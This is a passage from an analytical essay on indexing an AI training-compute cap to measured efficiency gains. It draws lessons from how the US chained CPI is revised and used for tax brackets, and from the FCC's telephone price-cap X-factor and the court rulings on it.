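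A multilateral index such as GEKS can reduce random error further by using comparisons between all pairs of years. If each of the 55 comparisons had an independent error of 1.5×, GEKS would bring the typical error in the ten-year gain down to a factor of 1.2. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because comparisons that involve the same generation usually share its measurement error. GEKS also does not reduce an error that repeats every year. If every one-year comparison is 1.5 times too high, every two-year comparison 2.25 times too high, and so on, the comparisons are all consistent with one another, and GEKS still overstates the ten-year gain by the factor of 58.

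The same goes for selection bias, missing post-training gains and a wrong conversion from capability to compute. These errors distort the data before any formula is applied, so even an index that passes every textbook test will carry them into the cap. Finding them requires evidence from a different method. For example, if each of five yearly links is 1.5 times too high, the chained gain is 7.6 times too high. An experiment that trains a model to the original level of performance with current methods would reveal an error that large, even if its own result were uncertain by a factor of 1.5.

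## How the US chained consumer price index is built, revised and used in law

A regulator who sets a cap each year needs the latest efficiency gain before good data on it exist. The US Treasury has had a similar problem since the end of 2017, when Congress tied income tax brackets to the Chained Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (C-CPI-U), whose newest figures are always provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) found little drift in this index between 1999 and 2017.

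### Why BLS created a second index

The standard US consumer price index, the CPI-U, tracks the cost of a fixed basket, so it overstates the rise in the cost of living when shoppers switch to goods that have become relatively cheap. *Introducing the Chained Consumer Price Index* (Cage, Greenlees and Jackman, 2003) traces the idea of correcting this substitution bias to a 1961 review committee. Three later studies estimated the bias at 0.1 to 0.27 percentage points a year.

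The best-known estimate of substitution bias came from the Boskin Commission, which reported to the Senate Finance Committee in December 1996. The commission put the bias at no more than 0.4 percentage points a year, according to Shoemaker (2013) in *10 Years of Comparative Results*. Even a small bias is expensive, because pensions and tax thresholds follow the index. The Congressional Research Service's *The Chained Consumer Price Index* reports that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 2004 that using the chained index for ten years would have cut the federal debt by about $200 billion.

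BLS dealt with the bias in two steps. In 1999 it began using a geometric mean within most categories of goods, which allows for people swapping one cheese for another. This lowered measured inflation by an estimated 0.28 percentage points a year. It also enlarged its spending survey by half to get the monthly household spending data it needed to allow for substitution between categories. It published the first C-CPI-U in August 2002 and kept the CPI-U as its main index.

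### Cells, weights and monthly links

Both indices start from the same 7,776 cells, one for each combination of 243 kinds of item and 32 areas, such as apples in Chicago. According to BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Chained Consumer Price Index*, statisticians first average the price changes within each cell, and the two indices differ only in how they combine the results.

BLS keeps the quantities in the CPI-U fixed for a year at a time and takes them from household spending two years earlier. It has updated them every year since January 2023. It previously updated them every two years, and before 2002 only about every ten. The CPI-U is therefore now also a chain, with yearly links.

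The C-CPI-U combines the cells with monthly Törnqvist links. The Congressional Research Service gives an example in which the price of beer falls from $4 to $2 and the price of wine rises from $10 to $19. A household buys more beer and less wine, but wine's share of its spending still rises from 60 to 76 per cent. The original basket costs 34 per cent more, while the Törnqvist index rises by 23.9 per cent.

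In any one month, few households in the survey buy a particular item in a particular area, so the raw weights vary widely. BLS averages each weight with those from the previous 11 months and from other areas. Shoemaker estimates that after this smoothing, the weights for two neighbouring months share about 90 per cent of their information. That probably helps explain the low drift, since weights that barely change from month to month cannot respond to a brief swing in prices.

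BLS considered steadier designs but rejected them. It judged that a yearly index would be much less useful and that national spending data would hide some of the substitution. Cage and colleagues say index theory gave them no guidance on many details, but in their simulations these made surprisingly little difference to the total.

### Waiting for the spending data

BLS knows prices within weeks, but spending data take about a year to collect and process. It decided to issue an early C-CPI-U figure and replace it later because it expected some users to make their own estimates if it waited for complete data. Under the original schedule, BLS published an initial figure for January 2009 in February 2009, an interim one in February 2010 and the final one in February 2011.

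The Congressional Research Service compared the successive figures for inflation over the 12 months to each December.

| Year | Initial C-CPI-U | Interim C-CPI-U | Final C-CPI-U | CPI-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 2004 | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 2005 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 2006 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2007 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 2008 | −0.4% | −0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
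| 2009 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 2010 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 2011 | 2.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% |

The initial figures differed from the final ones by an average of 0.23 points. The interim figures used newer data but differed by an average of 0.36 points, mainly because of 2008 and 2009. The ordinary CPI-U differed from the final C-CPI-U by an average of 0.22 points, so it was about as good a guide to the final figure as the initial estimate was. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), however, judged in *Use an Alternative Measure of Inflation to Index Some Parameters* that the early estimates had been closer to the final index than the CPI-U had, which may be true of months other than December.

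The initial estimates were still more accurate than the CPI-U over the nine years combined. They were too low in five years and too high in four, so their errors partly cancel and add up to only 0.5 points. The CPI-U was too high in eight of the nine years, and its errors add up to 1.8 points.

### The reforms of 2015

In January 2015 BLS began revising the index every quarter instead of every year. *Improving initial estimates of the Chained Consumer Price Index* (Klick, 2018) reports that this made the final figures available an average of 11 months earlier. Figures for January to March now become final the following February, those for April to June the following May, and so on.

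BLS also changed the formula for the early estimates. Without current spending data, it has to assume how people respond to prices. The old formula was a geometric mean, which assumes that each good keeps a constant share of spending. The new one is a constant-elasticity index:

price index = [Σ*s*₀(*p*₁/*p*₀)^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here *s*₀ is a good's earlier share of spending, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how strongly people respond to relative prices. When σ is 0, people buy the same quantities however relative prices change, and the formula gives the fixed-basket index. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches the geometric mean. BLS estimated σ at 0.6 from past changes in prices and spending shares, which means people buy about 6 per cent less of a good when its relative price rises by 10 per cent.

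Applied to beer and wine, the formulas give these results:

| Formula | Needs current spending data | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed basket (σ = 0) | no | 34.0% |
| Constant elasticity (σ = 0.6) | no | 20.9% |
| Geometric mean (σ = 1) | no | 11.4% |
| Törnqvist | yes | 23.9% |

Klick tested the two formulas for early estimates on data from 2000 to 2012. Revisions to 12-month inflation averaged 0.20 percentage points with the geometric mean and 0.13 with the constant-elasticity index, which came closer to the final figure in 83 of 132 months. The choice of 0.6 for σ is uncertain, because estimates for individual two-year periods imply values from 0.48 to 0.77. To keep the formula stable, BLS will change σ only if its best estimate moves by more than 0.1.

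These revisions are simulated. BLS describes the actual revisions to 12-month inflation as generally 0.2 points or less, but does not separate the years before and after the reform. Between 2015 and 2022, it revised the initial figure upwards in about a third of months.

### The gap over ten years

Shoemaker found that the CPI-U rose faster than the C-CPI-U by about 0.22 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2011. The gap widened to an average of 0.31 points a year from 2015 to 2024, calculated from the yearly changes in BLS's *Table 5. Chained Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2025), though the chained figure for 2024 was still provisional. Compounding the yearly changes gives the following totals.

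| Period | Rise in CPI-U | Rise in C-CPI-U | CPI-U relative to C-CPI-U at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2011 | 27.7% | 25.0% | 2.2% higher |
| 2015 to 2024 | 34.5% | 30.5% | 3.1% higher |

A payment of $1,000 a month at the start of 2015 would have grown to $1,345 if tied to the ordinary index and $1,305 if tied to the chained one. In the 12 months to May 2026, the CPI-U rose by 4.2 per cent and the C-CPI-U by a provisional 4.0 per cent (BLS, 2026).

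The gap varies, and Shoemaker could distinguish it from sampling error in only 79 of 120 months. In 2008 and 2020, the C-CPI-U rose slightly faster than the CPI-U. This can happen when changes in what people want move prices, rather than price changes leading people to buy different things. In 2020, for example, households shifted spending from travel, which became cheaper, to groceries, which became more expensive.

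### The month without prices

A federal government shutdown stopped BLS from collecting prices between 1 October and 12 November 2025. BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that, for most goods and services, it copied September's prices into October and then compared November's prices with the copies. October appeared to have no inflation, but November's link covered both months, so the error cancelled out.

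The error in rents took longer to correct. BLS divides its sample of homes into six groups and visits each group every six months. The group due in October had last reported in April, so BLS copied its April rents, and the rent index did not change. BLS visited the other groups over the next five months, but their rents could not make up for the missing increase, so the index stayed too low until BLS returned to the October group in April 2026. If rents had risen steadily by 0.3 per cent a month, the index would have shown no change in October, 0.3 per cent in each of the next five months, and 0.6 per cent in April.

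BLS knew that copying old prices understates inflation when prices are rising. It copied them anyway because its published handbook prescribed that method as a last resort. A new method would have required public notice and comment, and BLS feared that a last-minute judgement might look like manipulation. For most series, BLS never published an index for October 2025, so it could not publish 12-month inflation for October 2026, as its *Consumer Price Index* (2026) notes.

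The shutdown also interrupted the spending survey, which affects the C-CPI-U more than the ordinary index because the C-CPI-U uses monthly weights. This time BLS could take advice before the final figures were due. Two expert panels told it in May 2026 to prioritise publishing on time, and BLS summarises their views in *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys*. *Addressing missing consumer expenditure data due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations* (Stockburger and Perrins, 2026) sets out the method. Households in one part of the survey recall three months of spending, so BLS had some reports for every month and scaled them up by a factor of 1.5 or 3. For smaller purchases, which households record in diaries, it planned to use September's weights for October and December's for November.

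### Which figure counts for taxes

Congress adopted the C-CPI-U for tax brackets in the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of December 2017. The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, notes that Congress expected the change to help pay for tax cuts elsewhere in the act. When brackets rise more slowly, more income falls into the higher ones. A year before the act, congressional staff had estimated that a similar change would raise $157 billion over ten years.

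The rule is in section 1(f) of the *Internal Revenue Code*. The Treasury takes the average C-CPI-U over the 12 months to August and compares it with the average for a fixed base year to set the brackets for the following January. The base year is normally 2016, although the June 2026 text of section 1, *Tax imposed*, uses 2017 for the higher brackets. For amounts with an older base year, the law splices the two indices:

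adjustment factor = (CPI-U in 2016 ÷ CPI-U in base year) × (C-CPI-U now ÷ C-CPI-U in 2016)

The same subsection requires the Treasury to use the latest values available on the day BLS publishes its initial figure for August. For the 2027 brackets, that day fell in September 2026, and the average covered September 2025 to August 2026. Under BLS's schedule, only the first of those 12 monthly values was final by then.

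Section 1(f) has no provision for recalculating a year's brackets when BLS later revises the index, so taxpayers apparently keep any gain or loss from an early estimate. But the error does not carry over into later years, because the Treasury calculates each year's brackets from the base year, using revised figures for the years in between. CBO pointed out this advantage before the act passed.

The 12 months used for the 2027 tax brackets also included October 2025, which was missing from the index. BLS calculated its own 2025 averages from the 11 months it had, but section 1(f) has no rule for a missing month.

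### Why Social Security kept the older index

Social Security pensions follow the CPI-W, a version of the ordinary index that covers wage earners and clerical workers. BLS does not revise it after publication. Each year's increase depends on how much average prices from July to September rose from the same months a year earlier. When prices fell after the 2008 crisis, pensions stayed the same for two years. The next increase, in 2012, covered only the rise in prices above their 2008 level.

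Several groups, including a bipartisan deficit commission in 2010, proposed indexing pensions to the C-CPI-U. President Obama included a modified version in his 2013 budget proposal. Supporters argued that the ordinary index overcompensates pensioners by ignoring substitution. CBO estimated that Obama's proposal would reduce Social Security spending by $89 billion over ten years.

One objection to using the C-CPI-U for pension increases was that its final values come out too late. In 2013, the final values for the months used to set that year's increase were still more than half a year away. The increase would have had to rely on provisional figures, and pensioners might have resented an estimate that later proved too low.

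The other main objection was that pensioners buy different things from other people, including more health care, whose prices have generally risen faster than average. BLS's experimental index for people aged 62 and over rose 0.27 percentage points a year faster than the CPI-W between 1982 and 2010. The Congressional Research Service cautions that BLS may miss improvements in medical care, in which case the experimental index overstates pensioners' inflation. A cap that weights targets by all training runs instead of by danger would face the same objection.

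### What a regulator could copy

A treaty could define the cap the way the tax code defines brackets, by calculating it each year from the starting value. The regulator would divide the starting cap by the total efficiency gain since then, using the latest published figure for each year. Suppose efficiency triples every year, but the initial estimate is always a factor of 3.6 and the regulator corrects it a year later. The cap would then be 17 per cent too low every year. If the regulator instead divided the previous year's cap by each new initial estimate, the errors would compound, and the cap in year 10 would be less than a sixth of its correct level.

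The treaty should also specify the day the figures become binding. Under the American schedule, the Treasury has about three months between the August figure and the start of the tax year, and developers would need similar notice.

The regulator could also use the method BLS uses for its early estimates. It would know last year's shares of FLOP before this year's, and could estimate from past years how developers respond when a target becomes easier. In the earlier two-target example, where the multipliers are 2 and 10 and each target takes half of all FLOP in both years, the final Törnqvist gain is 4.47. Estimates using last year's shares are 3.33 with a fixed basket, 3.94 with σ at 0.6, and 4.47 with σ at 1. The estimate with σ at 1 matches the final gain because the shares did not change.

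A published rule for missing data would be just as useful. If the regulator could not measure progress one year, it could reuse the old compute requirements, which would leave the cap unchanged. If training efficiency tripled each year, the cap would then be three times too high until the next measurement. This error would be serious but predictable, and the next link would correct it for any target the regulator measured again.

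### Where the comparison fails

Much of the C-CPI-U's good record is due to prices changing slowly. Changing σ from 1 to 0.6 improved BLS's early estimates by an average of 0.07 percentage points. In the two-target example, using 0.6 when the right value is 1 would leave the cap 14 per cent too high after one year. For training, σ could be negative if developers put more runs into the targets that remain hard.

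BLS revises the C-CPI-U mainly because spending data arrive late. It already has the prices, which it collects from about 22,000 shops and other businesses and 6,000 homes. Its margin of error for a month's inflation is only 0.08 percentage points. The compute requirements for AI training, by contrast, are estimates that could be revised at any time. The MIT researchers who compared LSTMs with Transformers halved their estimate of the total gain to 2023 between two versions of the same paper. A treaty could declare a figure final after a year, but later research might still show that it was badly wrong.

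Nobody runs a survey of training runs that could supply the weights. MIRI's approval scheme would provide some of them, but only until the cap fell below 10^22 FLOP. Developers reporting their runs would also have more at stake than households reporting their spending. A household cannot noticeably change its own tax bracket by misreporting its grocery bill, but a developer that accounts for a fifth of all training compute could move the whole index by mislabelling its runs.

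## Rules for lowering a cap with an imperfect index

Even an unbiased index will push a cap too low if the cap can fall but never rise. Suppose training methods have stopped improving, but the regulator estimates one yearly link at 1.5 and the next at 0.67. The two links multiply to about 1, so the cap should end where it began. Under a one-way rule, it falls by a third after the first estimate, and the second cannot raise it.

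### The bias from a one-way rule

The size of the bias depends on how the treaty words the rule. In one version, the regulator estimates the cumulative gain afresh each year and lowers the cap whenever the new reading is the highest so far. After ten years, the cap reflects the highest of ten readings. Suppose there has been no true progress, and each reading has an independent error with a typical factor of 2. The logarithm of a reading then has a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.693. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

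ln(false gain) = 1.54 × 0.693 = 1.07

and the false gain is e^1.07, or about 2.9. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have fallen to 3.4 × 10^23.

In another version, the regulator multiplies yearly links but counts any link below 1 as 1. Let the typical error in a link be a factor of 1.5, which makes the standard deviation σ of its logarithm 0.405. With no true progress, half of the links come out below 1, and each of these adds zero to the logarithm of the chain. The average over all links, including the zeros, is

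σ ÷ √(2π) = 0.405 × 0.399 = 0.162

Ten links add up to 1.62, and e^1.62 is about 5. The cap ends at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, lower than in the first version even though the individual errors are smaller.

The bias shrinks when true gains are large, because a floor of 1 matters only if the estimate falls below 1. If efficiency triples in a year, the floor would apply only if the regulator underestimated the link by more than a factor of 3, which would happen about once in 300 links.

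| True yearly gain | Overstatement after ten years, with links floored at 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | factor of 5.0 |
| 1.2 | factor of 2.4 |
| 1.6 | factor of 1.3 |
| 3 | less than 1 per cent |

The highest-reading rule behaves similarly. When efficiency triples every year, the latest reading is nearly always the highest, and the overstatement after ten years is only about 7 per cent.

A one-way rule would therefore do the most harm under a plan like MIRI's, which also prohibits research into better algorithms. If the prohibition worked, true gains would be close to zero, and most changes in the index would be error.

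The usual reason for a one-way rule is caution. MIRI argues that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. It therefore wants conservative thresholds, but its agreement also lets the parties modify them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, also combined caution with room for revision in its *Order on Remand* (2003). It had to set the size of a subsidy fund from estimates ranging from $593 million to $978 million. It chose $650 million, partly because raising the figure later would be easier than cutting it.

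Nobody can undo the training of a dangerous model, but a regulator can raise a compute cap that turns out to be too low. This is a good argument for erring on the low side, but a one-way rule, which allows the cap to be lowered but never raised, undermines it because the regulator could no longer correct a cap that is too low. A better argument for a one-way rule is that developers would lobby less if no argument could ever raise the cap.

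A regulator bound by a one-way rule could halve each reading before using it. With no true progress and errors of a factor of 2, this would reduce the overstatement from 2.9-fold to about 1.5-fold. But if efficiency tripled every year, the cap would be nearly twice its proper level.

### Telephone price caps

The FCC's limits on telephone charges are an example of a regulator lowering a cap every year by an estimate of productivity. From 1991, the FCC capped what the largest local telephone companies could charge long-distance companies for using their lines at each end of a call. Until then it had tied prices to costs, which gave companies little reason to become more efficient. Under a cap, a company that cut its costs could keep much of the saving.

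The cap started at the prices of July 1990. It rose each year with inflation and fell by a percentage called the X-factor, which stood for the industry's expected productivity gains beyond those of the whole economy. Apart from adjustments for events outside a company's control, the formula in the FCC (2002) rulebook amounts to

cap this year = cap last year × (1 + inflation − X)

The caps formed a chain, so an error in one year's X stayed in every later cap. To show that it had obeyed the cap, a company calculated a second chained index from its own prices. Each link averaged the price changes using quantities from a recent base period, much like a Laspeyres link. New services entered the index at the first yearly filing after the base period in which they appeared. A similar delay affects new training targets.

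The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) based the first X on two studies of the industry's productivity growth. One estimated growth of 3.5 per cent a year since 1984, and the other 2.1 per cent a year for 1928 to 1989, according to *Bell Atlantic Telephone Companies v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. The FCC averaged the two to get 2.8 per cent, then added a "consumer productivity dividend" of 0.5 percentage points because it expected price caps to make companies more efficient.

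The FCC knew that the resulting 3.3 per cent might be wrong, so it used profits as a check. A company that chose this X had to return half of any profit above a 12.25 per cent rate of return, and all profit above 16.25 per cent, by accepting a lower cap the next year. A company with unusually low profits could raise its cap. The FCC expected companies to reach the upper thresholds only rarely, but by 1993 all seven regional Bell companies had done so, which suggested that X was too low.

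In the 1995 review, the local companies' trade association submitted a study that put productivity growth at 2.3 per cent. MCI, a long-distance company that paid the charges, put it at 5.9 per cent. The FCC kept its old method but dropped the data for 1984, an outlier it had earlier decided to include. This raised the estimate of recent growth from 3.5 to 5.0 per cent, and the FCC raised the minimum X to 4.0 per cent.

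Two years later, the FCC set a single X of 6.5 per cent for every company under the caps. It also stopped requiring companies to return high profits, because the requirement weakened their incentive to cut costs. Companies with low profits could still raise their prices.

### Why the court sent back the 6.5 per cent figure

The formula for the new X had two parts. The first was the difference in productivity growth between local telephone companies and the whole economy. The second was the difference in the growth of input prices, such as wages, between the economy and the industry. The FCC's estimates for single years ranged from −0.5 per cent for 1986 to 8.8 per cent for 1990, so the FCC looked at averages over six periods, all ending in 1995, alongside estimates by AT&T, another long-distance company.

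| Average X (per cent) | 1986–95 | 1987–95 | 1988–95 | 1989–95 | 1990–95 | 1991–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| AT&T | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

The FCC considered any figure from 5.2 to 6.3 per cent reasonable, chose 6.0, and added the 0.5-point dividend. The local companies calculated that each tenth of a point changed the industry's charges by $23 million, so choosing 6.0 instead of 5.2 made a difference of $184 million.

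In *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999), the D.C. Circuit rejected every reason the FCC had given for choosing 6.0. The FCC had given less weight to the 1986–95 average because the figure for 1986 was "improbably low", but its only evidence was that the figure differed from the others. It had also given less weight to the 1991–95 average because a jump in national productivity had lowered the figure for 1992. But the formula subtracts national productivity by design, so the court saw no reason to treat that year differently.

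The FCC had also pointed to an upward trend in X from 1992 to 1995. The court noted that X had risen until 1990 and then fallen until 1992, so the later rise might be part of a cycle. It also noted that neither part of the formula showed a trend by itself. Finally, the FCC had given some weight to AT&T's higher estimates after rejecting the methods that made them higher.

The court also wanted an explanation for the dividend. The FCC had introduced it because its original data came from before the price caps, but the newer data already included several years under them. The FCC's lawyers replied that letting companies keep high profits would bring further gains, but the FCC had never explained why these gains should also be worth 0.5 points.

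The FCC's mistake was to defend a precise figure with reasons that did not support it. The court did not find that 6.5 per cent was too high, and the data could hardly have shown whether it was. If the ten yearly estimates were independent readings of a steady rate, their average of 5.2 would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, as large as the gap between 5.2 and 6.0.

The court let the 6.5 per cent figure stand until mid-2000 while the FCC reconsidered. The FCC proposed three ways to re-estimate X, including for the years since 1997, but then adopted a plan from a coalition of local and long-distance companies. The plan kept X at 6.5 per cent for the main charges, but used it to set how fast prices would fall to agreed targets, not as an estimate of productivity. Once prices reached the targets, X would equal inflation and the cap would stop moving. In 2001 Judge Garza, writing for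 another appeals court, again sent the figure back for further analysis. By 2002, companies with 96 per cent of the lines had reached their targets. The FCC replied to the court in 2003 that it already knew from experience how a 6.5 per cent X would work and that nobody had proposed a different figure.

The dispute over the right rate continued for leased lines, which had a separate cap. X for these was 3 per cent in 2000 and 6.5 per cent for the next three years, then equalled inflation from 2004. The *Updated ETI Study*, by the consultancy Economics and Technology, Inc., reports that the firm's earlier work for business customers had found an average X of 11.01 per cent for 2000 to 2004. If that is right, the cap was much too loose. A draft FCC order (2017) proposed an X of 2 per cent for business data services.

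These disagreements are small compared with those over AI training efficiency. After ten years, a cap lowered by the trade association's 2.3 per cent a year would be 46 per cent higher than one lowered by MCI's 5.9 per cent. Over the same period, compute caps lowered to match yearly efficiency gains of 1.6-fold and 10-fold would come to differ by a factor of about 90 million.

### Four possible rules

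A treaty could turn an efficiency index into a cap in at least four ways.

| Rule | Data needed | Typical failure | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison with the starting year, at the original level of performance | A record of what the starting cap allowed, and new training runs that match it with current methods | Testers miss the best methods or tune them badly, so the gain looks too small | Mostly the public, through a loose cap |
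| Yearly chained Fisher index | Compute requirements for every target in each pair of years, and shares of FLOP in both | Drift and repeated errors build up | Developers if compute follows the fastest progress, the public if the index omits important gains |
| Chain corrected by a direct comparison every few years | Everything the chain needs, plus occasional test runs | The cap is wrong between checks, then jumps | Either side, but usually only until the next check |
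| Range set by Laspeyres and Paasche, with officials choosing | The same as for the Fisher index | The range misses the true gain, or officials give in to pressure | Whichever side has less influence over the officials |

With a direct comparison, old errors do not build up. If each test has a typical error of 1.5×, the cap is as accurate in year 10 as in year 1. Testing at the original level also excludes gains that exist only in larger runs. But error alone would typically make two successive tests differ by a factor of 1.8, which complicates a developer's planning for next year's run. The test also becomes less relevant over time, because current methods may produce a dangerous skill that the original test did not cover. A model could then match the old score and still be more dangerous than anything the starting cap allowed.

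A chained Fisher index can take in new targets and uses recent data, but its errors compound over the years, and shifts in what developers train can add drift. Checking the chain against a direct comparison limits both problems. Every third year, say, the regulator would:

1. use the best available methods to find how much compute now reaches the original level of performance;
2. divide the starting cap by that amount to get a direct estimate of the cumulative gain;
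3. replace the chained gain with the direct one, and continue the chain from there.

The cap would be least accurate when it depended on one test and the two links after it. If each of the three had an independent error of 1.5×, the typical combined error would be a factor of 2. If every link were 1.5 times too high, the link errors would compound to only 2.25× before the next test removed them.

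The FCC's rule on high profits served a similar purpose. The FCC concluded from the companies' profits that the first X was too low. The closest equivalent for a compute cap is to train a model at the current limit and check whether it outperforms the strongest model that the starting cap allowed.

The regulator should expect the chain and the test to disagree. With the errors above, the three-year chain and the test would typically differ by a factor of about 2.25 even if neither were biased. It would still make sense to use the test result, because it is more accurate. But a gap of that size would not prove that anyone had manipulated the chain.

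A range between Laspeyres and Paasche covers only the disagreement about weights, though it still seems more honest than a single figure. If every compute requirement is wrong by the same factor, both ends are wrong by that factor. In the ten-year example with targets A and B, the range from direct indices runs from 1,138 to 943,821, which would let officials choose almost any cap. Chaining narrows the range, but the true gain can fall outside it. In the earlier example where two targets improve fourfold in turn and developers concentrate on whichever is improving, the chained Laspeyres gain is 4.9 and the chained Paasche gain is 9.25, both above the true gain of 4.

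Letting officials choose within a range has another weakness. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FCC because the agency could not explain its choice within a range. A treaty that let officials choose would need to say in advance what counts as a good reason, for instance how to treat an outlying year or estimates from an interested company, and those rules would leave officials little to choose.

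The corrected chain looks like the best of the four rules, as long as the cap can rise as well as fall. If the regulator had reliable access to the best methods, it could test directly every year and keep the chain as a check on targets the original test omits.

### How often to link, and how far to move

More frequent readings make a one-way rule worse. If there were no true progress, the highest of ten yearly readings would overstate the cumulative gain 2.9-fold, and the highest of 40 quarterly readings would overstate it 4.5-fold. If each link were floored, 40 quarterly links as inaccurate as the yearly ones would produce a false gain of about 650-fold.

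Linking less often gives efficiency more time to improve between links, so each gain is larger relative to the error. If efficiency improves 1.2-fold a year and links have errors of 1.5×, ten floored yearly links overstate the gain 2.4-fold, while two five-year links of the same accuracy overstate it by less than 1 per cent. But if efficiency triples every year, waiting five years would leave the cap 243 times too high by the end, so yearly links are clearly better. A treaty could therefore base the interval on the size of recent gains, and require a new link only when the expected gain is well above the typical error.

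Limiting how far the cap can fall each year protects against a single bad estimate. Suppose the cap can fall by at most a factor of 4 a year, and the regulator mistakenly estimates a 400-fold gain. The cap falls from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^21, and the regulator has a year to find the mistake.

The limit delays the full reduction when a large gain is real. If efficiency improves tenfold in the first year and threefold in each year after that, the limit leaves the cap 2.5 times too high at first. The cap reaches its proper level in the fifth year if the regulator carries the unused part of the reduction forward. Otherwise, it stays 2.5 times too high permanently. A limit on increases should be no tighter than the limit on reductions, or it would bring back part of the one-way bias.

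The FCC used limits of both kinds. A company could raise prices in most categories by at most 5 per cent a year relative to the change in the cap, and in a few categories by at most 2 per cent. In 2000, the FCC also spread part of a large reduction over several years, because it thought a sudden cut could harm competition and wanted to give companies time to adjust.

### Correcting a wrong link

When the FCC decided in 1995 that an X of 3.3 per cent had been too low, it lowered each affected company's cap by 0.7 points for every year the company had used that figure. This set future caps where they would have been if X had been 4.0 per cent from the start. Companies did not have to refund past charges, so the D.C. Circuit held in 1996 that the correction was not retroactive.

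The FCC (1997) again concluded that its earlier method had understated productivity, but this time it corrected only one year. It told companies to recalculate their caps as if the 6.5 per cent figure had applied from July 1996. MCI wanted the correction to go back to 1991. The D.C. Circuit sided with the FCC, reasoning that companies would have less reason to become more efficient if they expected the regulator to keep taking back the benefits.

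The choice between a full and a partial correction would matter far more for compute. Suppose the regulator estimated three yearly links at 2 and later learns that each should have been 3. It has by then lowered a starting cap of 10^24 FLOP to 1.25 × 10^23. Correcting all three links lowers the cap to 3.7 × 10^22, but correcting only the latest lowers it to 8.3 × 10^22, which is 2.25 times the fully corrected cap.

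The FCC chose a partial correction because it wanted companies to find more efficient methods. That reason is also weaker here, since a treaty that limits AI capability does not need to reward developers for finding them. A full correction is therefore better, though it gives developers another reason to hide what they discover. The correction would be automatic if the regulator recalculated the cap from its starting value each year, as the Treasury does with tax brackets.

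Runs that were legal when they began should stay legal, just as telephone companies kept the revenue they had already earned. But correcting future caps makes up for a cap that was too low better than for one that was too high. Raising the cap lets developers carry out the runs they had to postpone, while lowering it does nothing about the models they have already trained.
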